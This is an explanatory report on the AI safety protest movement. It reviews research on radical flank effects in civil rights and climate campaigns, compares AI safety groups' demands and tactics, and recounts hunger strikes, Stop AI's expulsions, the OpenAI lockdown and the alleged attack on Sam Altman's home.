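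People who object to data centres are much better organised than AI safety advocates. By mid-2026, more than 800 local groups in 49 American states were opposing data centre projects, over twice as many as at the start of the year. In one small Pennsylvania town, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a planned centre, and the project did not go ahead. Several times as many people signed that petition as attended what PauseAI called the largest AI safety protest ever held.

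### Why most worried people stay at home

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a research organisation that studies protest, published a preregistered randomised trial of which AI harms move people to act. The researchers had 3,467 British adults read about different harms, then measured their willingness to act. On an index of the results, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to human relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The scores rank the harms against one another and are not percentages of people willing to act.

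By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had also signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is a large share for any campaign, though signing takes a few seconds and the petition was right in front of them.

Extinction ranks last despite being the largest harm on the list, which is hard to explain by the stakes alone. The decision rule for joining a campaign suggests another reason, that people multiply the stake by their own chance of making a difference. A resident who speaks against a data centre at a council meeting may stop it, but can do very little about a research programme in San Francisco, let alone one in Beijing. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that the task is less to persuade people that superintelligence is bad than "that they can make a difference."

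Job losses also suggest that the issues that worry people most are not always the ones that move them to act. They ranked second among the worries in the Seismic survey but reached little more than half the top score in the British trial. Campaigners who choose their message from a list of people's biggest worries may therefore pick an ineffective one.

The September surge does not necessarily contradict the trial, even though a warning about extinction brought in more recruits than anything else the movement had tried. Social Change Lab measured how the average reader responds to a short text, while Coxon's warning reached most of the country. One British adult in a thousand is about 55,000 people, so a message can fail with almost everyone and still transform a tiny organisation. An insider's resignation is also more convincing than a passage in a survey, and the trial took place before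 the resignation.

Some people who support a cause don't take part because nobody they know is taking part. The sociologist Doug McAdam compared volunteers who went to Mississippi for Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register black voters, with applicants who withdrew. Both groups believed in the cause, but those who went had more friends among the other participants and more experience of activism. The AI safety movement developed among researchers and donors, so most people who share its concerns have no friend in a local group, and many towns have no group to join.

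### The dispute over a mass movement

In September 2025, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that safety advocates should not try to fill this gap. Leicht thinks the technical case for AI safety can't hold a popular movement together, so organisers would have to draw on people's feelings about jobs, the environment and big technology companies, which would then become the movement's focus. A popular movement also needs a fixed demand, while useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. Leicht notes that a movement built in 2023 around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a particular threshold of computing power, would by now be campaigning for something unworkable. AI safety campaigners would find it harder to change demands than road safety campaigners, who can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether deaths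 are falling. There is no such visible measure for the risk of extinction.

He also thinks a movement could damage the genuine public sympathy AI safety already has and the credibility of its experts. His main example is the US Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a ban on state AI laws. He argues that senators believed opposition to the ban was spontaneous, and would have taken it less seriously if safety donors had spent the previous year organising it. In his view, politicians care about 5,000 activists only as a sign of what millions of others think, and activists recruited by donors are a poor sign of that. Protesters' mistakes would also damage the credibility of the researchers and lobbyists who share the AI safety label. He would prefer narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as artists, workers or the young.

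PauseAI's leaders reply that politicians who accept the argument still do nothing, because no voters are asking them to. They cite Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who told them in February 2026 that she agreed with them but needed more public support. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an American advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will eventually legislate on AI and the organised groups that take part will shape the result. He and Sherman would recruit people who worry about children, surveillance, jobs and data centres. Existential risk is already at the bottom of the public's list of concerns, so they think advocates who focus on it have little to lose by joining a coalition.

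The British trial supports both McCoy's view that other harms mobilise more people and Leicht's fear about what those people will ask for. Someone who joins to protect the local water supply may be satisfied when the data centre moves to the next county. The important question is whether people who join for one reason stay for another, and there is little evidence on that. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. They did not test whether campaigning on immediate harms makes people more concerned about existential risk. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes the February march in London as a coalition with mixed motives, whose members had agreed on slowing down. PauseAI, which is not a neutral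 source, says that people who came because of present-day harms ended the day supporting a pause.

The October walkout partly confirms Leicht's prediction about demands. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists founded Irreplaceable. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including the Women's March, National Nurses United and Food & Water Watch, and only a few of the partners work mainly on AI. Some of the signs in San Francisco were about water. Yet the common demand was a freeze on AI development, which is close to what PauseAI has wanted since 2023. The other movements adopted the safety campaigners' demand rather than replacing it with their own. A call to pause "the most advanced systems" also stays relevant longer than Leicht's examples, because the systems it covers change as the technology advances.

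Leicht's prediction about accusations of fake support had come true by September 2026. Welborn (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, mocked a small protest for the conservative site Hot Air. There is less evidence that such accusations have done harm. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the main pro-industry political fund received no new donations in the quarter before the November elections, and that voters wanted regulation. Leicht could fairly answer that voters wanted regulation before anyone organised them, and that the pro-safety political funds depend more on money than on members.

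The evidence on expert credibility also partly supports him. On the Tuesday in September when PauseAI protested outside Downing Street, the British minister Louise Haigh told a trade union conference that the government must "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of the technology. She meant experts, and an expert was the reason the protest had grown. But protest and expert authority therefore rose together that month, which does not fit well with the theory that one undermines the other.

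Expert lobbying may be enough to win moderate AI rules, while costly ones need voters who will punish a politician for giving way. PauseAI's claim that politicians won't act without a constituency is too strong. The European Union passed its AI Act, and California its disclosure law, before AI safety protests drew more than a few hundred people. In Britain, three staff at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded over a hundred parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures. But the European law has since faced delays, Britain's planned AI bill has stalled, and none of these measures would have cost the industry nearly as much as a pause. Opponents of data centres, who do have a constituency, stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. No government has come close enough to a pause to test whether costly rules need that kind of voter support.

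On balance, McCoy and Sherman are right about what gets people to turn out, and Leicht is right that experts have so far had more influence than crowds. His worst fears have not come true, but the movement can gather only about a thousand people at best, which is too few to test them.

### Whether AI safety has demobilised

PauseAI's first British protest drew two people in 2023, the London march of February 2026 drew about 300, and PauseAI's rally that November drew perhaps 1,000. These figures don't show a fall in participation, and the two smallest gatherings of 2026 are weak evidence of one because they took place on working days. The movement's problem is better described as a failure to mobilise, because tens of millions of people agree with some of its demands but almost none of them have taken any action.

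Official acceptance could still have prevented a larger movement from forming, since the British summit and the American executive order of 2023 may have reassured people who would otherwise have joined. But participation was tiny before either of them, and it grew fastest in the autumn of 2026, when the subject was more mainstream than ever. However, the publicity that autumn was alarming, and the anti-nuclear record suggests that people stop participating when they are reassured. The thousands who signed up in September are the first large group of supporters the AI safety movement could lose. They will have demobilised if they stop turning up after a government announces a serious restriction on AI development but still tell pollsters they are worried.

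## How radical groups affect support for moderate ones

Leicht fears that protesters will damage the credibility of AI safety researchers, which would be a radical flank effect. Sociologists have studied these effects in other movements since the 1970s and still disagree about whether radicals usually help or harm moderates.

Radical groups can increase support for moderate ones through contrast. Someone who has just read about activists pouring blood over meat lorries may find a group that sings outside factory farms mild. Jo Freeman, who introduced the term "radical flank" in 1975, wrote that other feminists could "appear respectable" beside revolutionary women's groups. Radicals can also reduce support for moderates through assimilation, or guilt by association. The same reader may think of both groups as "animal rights people" and like all of them less. One person can have both reactions,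 so a study of public support usually measures only their net effect.

### Haines on civil rights funding

In 1984 the sociologist Herbert Haines used data on outside donations to study whether militant black activists had mostly helped or hurt moderate organisations in the American civil rights movement. Many people believed the militants had provoked a white backlash against the moderates. If so, outside supporters should have given the moderates less as the militants became prominent.

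Haines gathered figures on the income that seven organisations received from outside sources, such as individual donors, churches, foundations and government, between 1952 and 1970. He ranked the organisations from most moderate to most radical: the National Urban League, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Southern Regional Council, Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC).

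Haines concluded that radicals in the US civil rights movement helped to increase moderate groups' funding. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) reviews his book on the subject and summarises his figures. Moderate groups received more outside income from 1957 onwards, and the movement's total rose dramatically during the 1960s, but SNCC and CORE received less after 1965.

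A single organisation, the Urban League, accounted for a large part of the growth. The lecture slides *Organizational Issues* chart Haines's figures on a scale that runs to $16 million a year with the Urban League included and $3.5 million without it.

Reports from the time also describe money moving towards moderates. According to JTA's *Militant Negro Groups Lose Jewish Support Charged with Anti-Semitism*, a 1966 news agency story, contributions to King's organisation fell from $1.5 million in 1965 to under $1 million in 1966. SNCC's New York director said the group was getting 40 to 45% less than usual for the time of year, while the NAACP was approaching a new peak. Joseph Willen, a leading figure in Jewish philanthropy in New York, said he had switched his support to the Urban League and a smaller fund. A switch like his gives moderates more money without adding to the movement's total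 income, but it can't explain the whole pattern because that total also grew.

The timing doesn't prove that radicals caused the increase, because other events might also have attracted donations. *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (Dobson, 2014) describes the events of 1963, when police in Birmingham, Alabama, turned dogs and water cannon on children, a gunman murdered the NAACP's Medgar Evers, and President Kennedy promised a civil rights law. A donor who was horrified by Birmingham or hopeful about the law had good reason to give to the NAACP even if he had never heard of Malcolm X. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the Ford Foundation also made several grants between 1965 and 1970, and a few large grants can greatly increase an organisation's income.

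Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert, also cited in the slides, found that protest came before outside funding, so donors are unlikely to have started the protests. Their finding doesn't show whether donors were reacting to radicals in particular or to a wave of protest that included moderates.

Haines's data have large gaps too. He had to estimate or omit 46% of the income figures, partly because King's organisation and CORE would not disclose their full accounts. His records for the moderates were more complete, so the rise in their income is better established than the fall in the radicals' income.

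His figures are strong evidence against a backlash in which donors abandoned moderates and radicals alike, but weaker evidence that moderates benefited from contrast. King's losses may even be a case of assimilation. He was still committed to nonviolence in 1966, yet his organisation lost at least a third of its contributions that year, when "black power" became a national slogan. Alan Gartner, a former CORE official, instead thought that some northern whites had been generous while the money helped black people in the South, and became less so once the conflict reached their own cities.

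### Two experiments with an identical moderate group

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) describes a further problem with historical evidence. A group losing attention to a moderate rival may turn to radical tactics in desperation. A historian would then find radicals and successful moderates side by side, even though the moderates succeeded first. The researchers avoided this problem by running two experiments with 2,772 Americans recruited online, split roughly equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

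Each participant read about two organisations in the same movement. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four versions of the first organisation, which had either moderate or radical tactics and either moderate or radical demands. Participants rated this organisation, then read about the second, a moderate group whose description was the same for everyone. Because the assignment was random, differences in support for the moderate group could be attributed to the version of the first organisation that participants had read about.

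The animal rights experiment had 1,116 participants. Groups with moderate demands wanted better conditions on factory farms, while those with radical demands wanted people to stop using animals for food altogether. Groups with moderate tactics held peaceful marches and teach-ins. Those with radical tactics blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers.

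The other 1,656 people took part in the climate experiment. In this one, the neighbour wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. The radical activists damaged oil companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

| Neighbour's tactics and demands | Support for the moderate animal rights group (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
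|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate demands | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Radical tactics, moderate demands | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Moderate tactics, radical demands | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical tactics, radical demands | 5.17 | 72.80 |

Combining the two kinds of demand, average support for the moderate animal rights group was 5.25 beside a neighbour with radical tactics and 5.01 beside a peaceful one. For the moderate climate group, the averages were 73.15 and 69.31. To compare the experiments, each gap can be divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary:

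(5.25 − 5.01) ÷ 1.70 ≈ 0.14

(73.15 − 69.31) ÷ 27.8 ≈ 0.14

An effect of 0.14 standard deviations is small. If one person is picked at random from each condition, the one who read about radical tactics will be more supportive about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a loss of 0.95 points, while support for the moderate group rose by 0.24. The radicals lost about four points for every point the moderates gained. A movement might accept that tradeoff if the moderates do the negotiating and the radicals don't need to be popular, but it would be a bad one if the radicals are trying to recruit.

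Unlike radical tactics, radical demands made no clear difference to support for the moderate group in either experiment. They did reduce support for the group making them, by 1.93 points in the animal rights experiment, about twice as much as radical tactics did. Simpson and colleagues suspect that people take more notice of what activists have done than of what they say they want. Most AI protest groups make sweeping demands but protest peacefully. Such groups may struggle to win support themselves, but these experiments give little reason to think that they help or harm their moderate allies.

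The effect of radical tactics may depend on the demands of the group using them. In the table, radical tactics raised support for the moderate animal rights group by 0.42 points when the other group had moderate demands, but by only 0.05 when its demands were also radical. The climate results lean the same way, with gains of 5.08 and 2.61 respectively. Neither difference is statistically reliable. If the pattern is real, moderates benefit most from groups that have similar demands but use more radical tactics.

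Participants' other answers fit contrast. When they read about another group using radical tactics, they saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more. In the climate experiment, they were also slightly more willing to sign its petitions or attend its events. But there was slight evidence of assimilation too. People who read about radical tactics were more likely to think that others supported the moderate group, and once the researchers controlled for this, the remaining direct effect of those tactics on support was negative.

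The experiments made it easy to contrast the two groups. People read about them within minutes of each other, and no politician or newspaper told them that the groups were really the same. Every participant also read about a second group, so the results show that a moderate group gets more support when presented with a radical group than with a peaceful one, but not whether it would get even more on its own.

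### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

Markus Ostarek and colleagues at Social Change Lab, which also ran the British trial of messages about AI, looked for the same effect in a real campaign. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. The researchers knew the dates in advance, so the polling company YouGov was able to question 1,741 people on 4 November, three days before the protests began. It reached 1,415 of them again in the days after they ended.

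Between the two surveys, the share of people who supported Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Support for its goals rose from 50.4% to 53.7%.

A before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened without the protests. The United Nations climate conference, COP27, opened on 6 November and put climate change in the news for the whole period. Nearly everyone in Britain had heard of Just Stop Oil, so the researchers had no comparable group who hadn't.

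The researchers tried to separate the effect of the protests from that of the conference by comparing individuals. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose the most also tended to show the largest increases in support for Friends of the Earth. Support for climate policies rose across the sample too, but no faster among those people. The researchers therefore attribute the change in policy support to the conference, and at least some of the change in support for Friends of the Earth to the protests.

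Their argument is reasonable, but by their own figures the protests explain at most about a third of the rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point of awareness went with an extra 0.09 points of support for Friends of the Earth. If that link is entirely causal, greater awareness produced about 0.02 points (0.21 × 0.09) of the actual 0.06-point rise. The link may not be causal at all, since a person who starts following environmental news will probably learn more about both groups. The survey also asked about the two groups together, which the researchers acknowledge may have sharpened the contrast.

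Despite these warmer feelings, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil were no more willing to sign a petition for Friends of the Earth, give it money or attend its events. Social Change Lab had found that willingness to act increased after Just Stop Oil's earlier campaign in April 2022, which targeted oil depots instead of drivers.

### Studies that found little or no gain for moderates

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a much larger experiment in France, which tested how 8,001 people reacted to a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. Support for a more moderate climate group did not rise. The more extreme the protest, the less people supported the activists responsible, the less willing they were to join the climate movement, and the less they supported policies such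 as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies.

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, got different results from two smaller experiments. Participants read an invented newspaper article about a movement that was entirely nonviolent, entirely violent, or mostly nonviolent with a radical flank. One experiment, with 485 people, concerned a British campaign against a university's cuts to sustainable catering. A radical flank made people more willing to join or donate to the moderates. The other experiment, with 455 people, concerned an American campaign against fracking, a method of extracting gas and oil. In that experiment, the moderates did not gain support, but the radicals lost support.

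Sample size may explain some of this disagreement. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, researchers need about 800 people per condition. Dasch and colleagues had roughly 160, so they could easily have missed an effect that small, and any effect they did detect may look larger than it is. If the French researchers divided their sample evenly among four protests and a control condition, they had about 1,600 people in each. They would probably have found the American effect if it existed in France, so their result is the best reason to doubt that contrast works everywhere.

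None of these studies, however, reports that people turned against the moderates. On this evidence, moderates can't count on benefiting from radicals, but there is also little sign of the direct damage to their reputation that many of them fear.

### Damage to the protesters and to the cause

People who carry out extreme protests usually lose support. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments on movements that included animal rights and opposition to abortion and to Donald Trump. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Nittle, 2021) describes how even sympathisers disapproved. Conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals became less supportive of anti-Trump protesters who stopped his supporters from driving to a rally.

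Many activists seem not to expect this. In a pilot survey of 121 of them, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they believed such tactics would increase popular support.

Two of the three researchers behind these experiments also worked on the 2022 study that found a benefit for moderates. The results are compatible because they concern different groups. Activists who block a clinic can make themselves unpopular and still increase support for an organisation that only writes to legislators.

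The effect on the cause itself is less consistent. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian students and one with 511 people in Britain. Participants in both thought worse of activists who blockaded a building and sprayed it with paint than of activists who held a peaceful rally. But the British participants who read about the blockade were more concerned about climate change afterwards and more inclined to act on it.

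Real news coverage had similarly mixed effects in preliminary results from Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*. The researchers collected mainstream British news articles about disruptive environmental protests over two years, chose 100 at random and showed each to about 26 people. They compared these 2,573 readers with 649 people who had read nothing.

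| | Without an article | Change among readers (apparently in percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Named the environment among Britain's top problems | 13% | +13 |
| Supported three environmental policies on average | 47% | +3 |
| Described themselves as environmentalists | 54% | −5 |

Vandeweerdt and her co-author lean towards calling the protests beneficial because they think support for policies matters more than whether people call themselves environmentalists. When they asked twelve colleagues, six agreed, one thought identity mattered more, and five couldn't decide. For a movement that already has sympathetic politicians and needs votes for a bill, policy support is probably the better measure. A movement that is short of members should worry more about identity, because people who don't see themselves as environmentalists are less likely to join an environmental group. The researchers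 didn't ask about moderate organisations, and they measured opinions only immediately after people had read a single article.

French participants turned against climate policies after reading about extreme protests, while British participants in Vandeweerdt's study became slightly more supportive. The type of protest doesn't obviously explain the difference, since Vandeweerdt found that the details of the activists' actions had little measurable effect.

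### What could reconcile the results

Violence may partly explain why some radical groups reduce support for moderates, but it can't explain the experimental results. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) cite Deana Rohlinger's research on the American anti-abortion movement, where moderates sometimes benefited from more extreme groups' rhetoric but had to distance themselves when those groups used violence. In Spain, support for the anti-austerity movement fell after a riot broke out during a protest while a national survey was under way. In the experiments, however, American participants who read about stone-throwing became more favourable to moderates, while French participants who read about an occupied office did not.

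A better candidate explanation is how separate the groups appear to be. The American experiments gave the moderate group its own name, tactics and staff, so people could easily like one organisation and dislike the other. Moderates who belong to the same organisation as the radicals lack that separation. In February 1966 an official of CORE's branch in Mount Vernon, New York, said publicly that Hitler had not killed enough Jews. CORE's national office eventually expelled him and suspended the branch. By then several major Jewish contributors had resigned from CORE's advisory board, and many Jews thought it had acted too slowly. Contributions to the whole organisation fell "significantly," according to its associate national director.

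Opponents can also create this connection on purpose by persuading the public that the two groups are one. Simpson and colleagues expect this to weaken the benefit to moderates, and think it might turn the benefit into harm. They expect moderates who publicly reject the radicals to gain more. Their experiments tested neither prediction. Separateness is a plausible explanation, but it will lack direct evidence until someone varies how closely connected the groups appear.

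Dasch and colleagues found that people who already favoured the movement's cause reacted more strongly to its tactics. After the M25 protests, people who already identified with Friends of the Earth seemed to become more supportive of climate policies, while others seemed to become less so, but the pattern was too weak to be reliable. In the American experiments, by contrast, Democrats and Republicans responded to the presence of a radical group in much the same way.

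People also judge the same act differently depending on who does it. In *Public Support for Pro-environment and Environment-Critical Movements*, De Kleer, De Vries and van Teutem (2025) described protests by farmers or climate activists to 2,528 people in the Netherlands. Disruption and violence generally lowered support for both groups, but farmers kept more support than climate activists who did the same things. The gap was widest among right-leaning people with less education and little trust in science and politics. The popular daily newspaper *De Telegraaf* had also covered the climate activists much more negatively than the farmers. A blockade may therefore reduce support for an unpopular movement more than for a popular one, although the study did not measure how it would affect moderates on either side.

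The time between hearing about the two groups could also matter. People tend to compare groups described one after the other. But someone who saw a road blockade on television in March and gets a leaflet from a moderate group in June may remember only that climate activists are annoying. Simpson and colleagues raise this possibility and recommend experiments that vary the delay. If this happens, experiments that describe both groups in a single sitting overstate how much radicals help moderates in ordinary life.

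Belinda Robnett and Rebecca Trammell have suggested that radicals are more likely to help moderates at the height of a movement, before the authorities have made concessions, and more likely to damage them once the movement is declining. The American civil rights movement roughly fits this pattern. Income grew across the movement in the early 1960s, and King's organisation and SNCC began losing donors soon after Congress had passed the two main civil rights laws. If they are right, radicals are most likely to harm a movement that has just won official acceptance. One American movement is weak evidence for this, and the experiments can't test it because each one looked at a single point in time.

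### Donations and policy

Donations can change a lot even when public opinion barely moves. An effect of 0.14 standard deviations is small across a whole country, but a few wealthy donors who switch organisations can change a group's budget in a year. Donors also tend to know the groups better than the public does, so they may more easily tell moderates from radicals. The 1966 figures are consistent with this. The British panel study found no change in ordinary people's willingness to donate, but it doesn't show how foundations or rich individuals would have reacted.

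Governments can respond to radicals even when public opinion doesn't change. Officials who fear disorder may offer concessions to moderates because moderates are easier to deal with. Chenoweth and Schock note that collective bargaining and the eight-hour day became negotiable in the United States only after more radical socialist unions had mobilised in the early twentieth century. Companies sometimes do the same. When the Rainforest Action Network threatened protests against the office-supply chain Staples to make it sell more recycled paper, Staples asked the more moderate Environmental Defense Fund for help.

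Haines believed that Congress had acted for similar reasons. It passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and both laws met old demands of the moderate organisations. According to Morgan, Haines counted the laws among the benefits of groups such as the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers. The Panthers were founded in 1966, so they can't have contributed. Malcolm X, then the best-known spokesman for the Black Muslims, more plausibly did. Dobson thinks his speeches almost certainly made other civil rights leaders look reasonable to white Americans, but gives most of the credit to the protests that King and others led.

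Whether those protests count as a radical flank depends on the comparison. King was moderate compared with Malcolm X but radical compared with the NAACP, which preferred lawsuits and lobbying to the kind of protests that got many of King's followers jailed. If King was the radical, the laws of 1964 and 1965 are evidence that confrontational but nonviolent protest can help moderates who lobby. They are weak evidence of what happens when a movement's radicals use violence or reject its main goals.

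The political scientist Devashree Gupta has modelled the bargaining as a sequence of choices. Moderates decide whether to distance themselves from the radicals, and the authorities then decide whether to make concessions. Concessions benefit only the moderates if they have distanced themselves, and the whole movement if they haven't. If the authorities refuse, a strong government can suppress everyone. Under a weak government, moderates who broke with the radicals lose influence to them, whereas a united movement may still win. Distancing therefore helps moderates only if the authorities are willing to concede something.

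In the widest historical comparison, Chenoweth and Schock examined 106 mass nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to see whether an armed group fighting for the same cause made success more or less likely. They found no general pattern, though armed groups seemed to help some campaigns and harm others. Most of these campaigns were trying to overthrow a government or win independence, and armed struggle is far more extreme than blocking a motorway, so the comparison is weak evidence about ordinary protest in a democracy.

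## Radical and moderate groups in AI safety

AI safety groups are hard to rank from moderate to radical, because groups with sweeping demands often use cautious tactics. PauseAI wants a worldwide halt to developing the most advanced AI systems, but it forbids its members to break the law. Another activist held a week-long hunger strike and later organised a march with a much milder demand.

### Demands and tactics

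The table lists the main groups and individuals, roughly in order of how confrontational their tactics are. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any human.

| Group or person | Demand | Tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers at AI companies | More computing power and attention for safety work | Research and internal argument |
| Think tanks | Testing, disclosure and similar rules | Reports and meetings with officials |
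| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence | Lobbying legislators |
| PauseAI and PauseAI US | A global halt to the most advanced systems | Legal protests and lobbying |
| Michaël Trazzi | A promise from each company to pause if all the others do | A hunger strike, then a legal march |
| Elliot Callender | Any one of eight concessions from Anthropic | A hunger strike |
| Stop AI | A permanent global ban on superintelligence | Nonviolent protest, including blockades that break the law |

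ControlAI's demand is about as radical as Stop AI's, but its tactics are closer to a think tank's, since its staff spend their time talking to members of parliament. Tactics are probably the better predictor of flank effects, because in the American experiments radical tactics changed support for moderate groups and radical demands did not.

What counts as radical also depends on who is judging. Sam Kirchner, who co-founded Stop AI, said in 2024 that PauseAI might look radical to "AI people and techies" but not to the general public. Polls on slowing AI down provide some support for his claim.

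Funding links some groups that use different tactics. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, is PauseAI's largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). The institute works through letters and experts, but it also funds street protests, though only legal ones.

### The hunger strikes of 2025

In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence. They addressed the AI companies directly, whereas recent hunger strikes by climate activists were mostly aimed at governments. Guido Reichstadter, Stop AI's other co-founder, fasted outside Anthropic's headquarters. In 2022 he had climbed a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's decision on abortion.

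Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. He had been to a short PauseAI protest and found it too easy to ignore. He told Transformer that putting pressure on a company requires coming every day and "actually being annoying."

None of the companies is known to have changed its plans in response, but other activists didn't shun Trazzi. He later organised the Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco in March 2026, where Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spoke. The march called on chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else did too. Stop AI also took part, although it has broken the law and PauseAI US insists on obeying it.

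### The lockdown at OpenAI

Kirchner and Reichstadter were both involved in PauseAI before founding Stop AI in 2024. They wanted to use illegal methods, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors, and Elmore refused. "I kicked them out," she told Goldman. Police later arrested protesters for locking the front doors of an OpenAI office. In November 2025, a member of Stop AI's legal defence team served Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a subpoena while he was on stage.

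Later that month Kirchner allegedly assaulted another member who had refused him access to the group's money. Stop AI said he had also renounced nonviolence. It expelled him, told the police it feared for the safety of AI developers, and alerted security staff at the major AI companies. On 21 November callers told police that he was threatening to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people."

OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay indoors, and to remove their badges and avoid clothes with the company's logo when they left. WIRED's report on the lockdown listed Stop AI, PauseAI and Kirchner's earlier group, No AGI, together as organisers of protests at AI companies.

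PauseAI US responded with a statement setting out how it differs from Stop AI. PauseAI US volunteers sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and follow the law. Organisers turn away placards showing blood or anything else that might suggest violence, and assign a volunteer to keep the pavement clear. But PauseAI US also had to acknowledge in the statement that it had worked with Kirchner on a protest outside OpenAI in February 2024.

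Others blamed the movement's ideas. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* used the case to argue that predictions of extinction can radicalise people. "Doomer" is a mostly hostile name for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe.

A judge issued a warrant for Kirchner's arrest because he missed a court hearing on the day of the lockdown, not because of the alleged threats. He was still missing in April 2026. Police jailed Reichstadter in early December 2025 for allegedly breaking a court order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. Stop AI says it removed him that year as well.

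### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in with a chair. Prosecutors say he told guards he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. They also say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. According to court documents that Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) describe, he had written about "our impending extinction."

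He had some contact with both protest groups but belonged to neither. PauseAI said he had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over two years, none of which explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act." Stop AI said he joined its online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When told it would, he stopped posting.

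Moreno-Gama faces federal and state charges. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) lists attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson in the state case on 5 May (Newsday, 2026). His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis and accuses prosecutors of turning "a vandalism case" into attempted murder, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. Both cases were still pending on 8 July, when a judge scheduled the state preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

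Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* describes how mainstream safety groups quickly distanced themselves from the attack. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the violence. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, went further, saying it was time to think about how to keep debates on AI safety from inspiring extremism.

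The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted with John Sherman over remarks alone, little more than two weeks after making him its director of public engagement. Clips had emerged from a podcast in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and "burn them down." Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. The centre protected its own reputation but could not remove him from the movement, and he now runs a different advocacy group and still gives interviews about AI safety.

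Altman asked the public to tone down the debate, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. The White House reacted more aggressively. Two days after the attack, its AI adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that "doomers" should look seriously at "what they have helped incite," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Many social media users approved of the attack. On Instagram, people posting under apparently real names asked how to contribute to the suspect's bail. The blogger thezvi, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, notes that these comments came from the general public and had nothing to do with existential risk. This complicates the usual picture of a radical flank, because the AI safety groups were more hostile to the violence than many people outside the movement.

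### Protests after the attack

Confrontational but peaceful protest continued after the violence. On 10 August 2026, police removed 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

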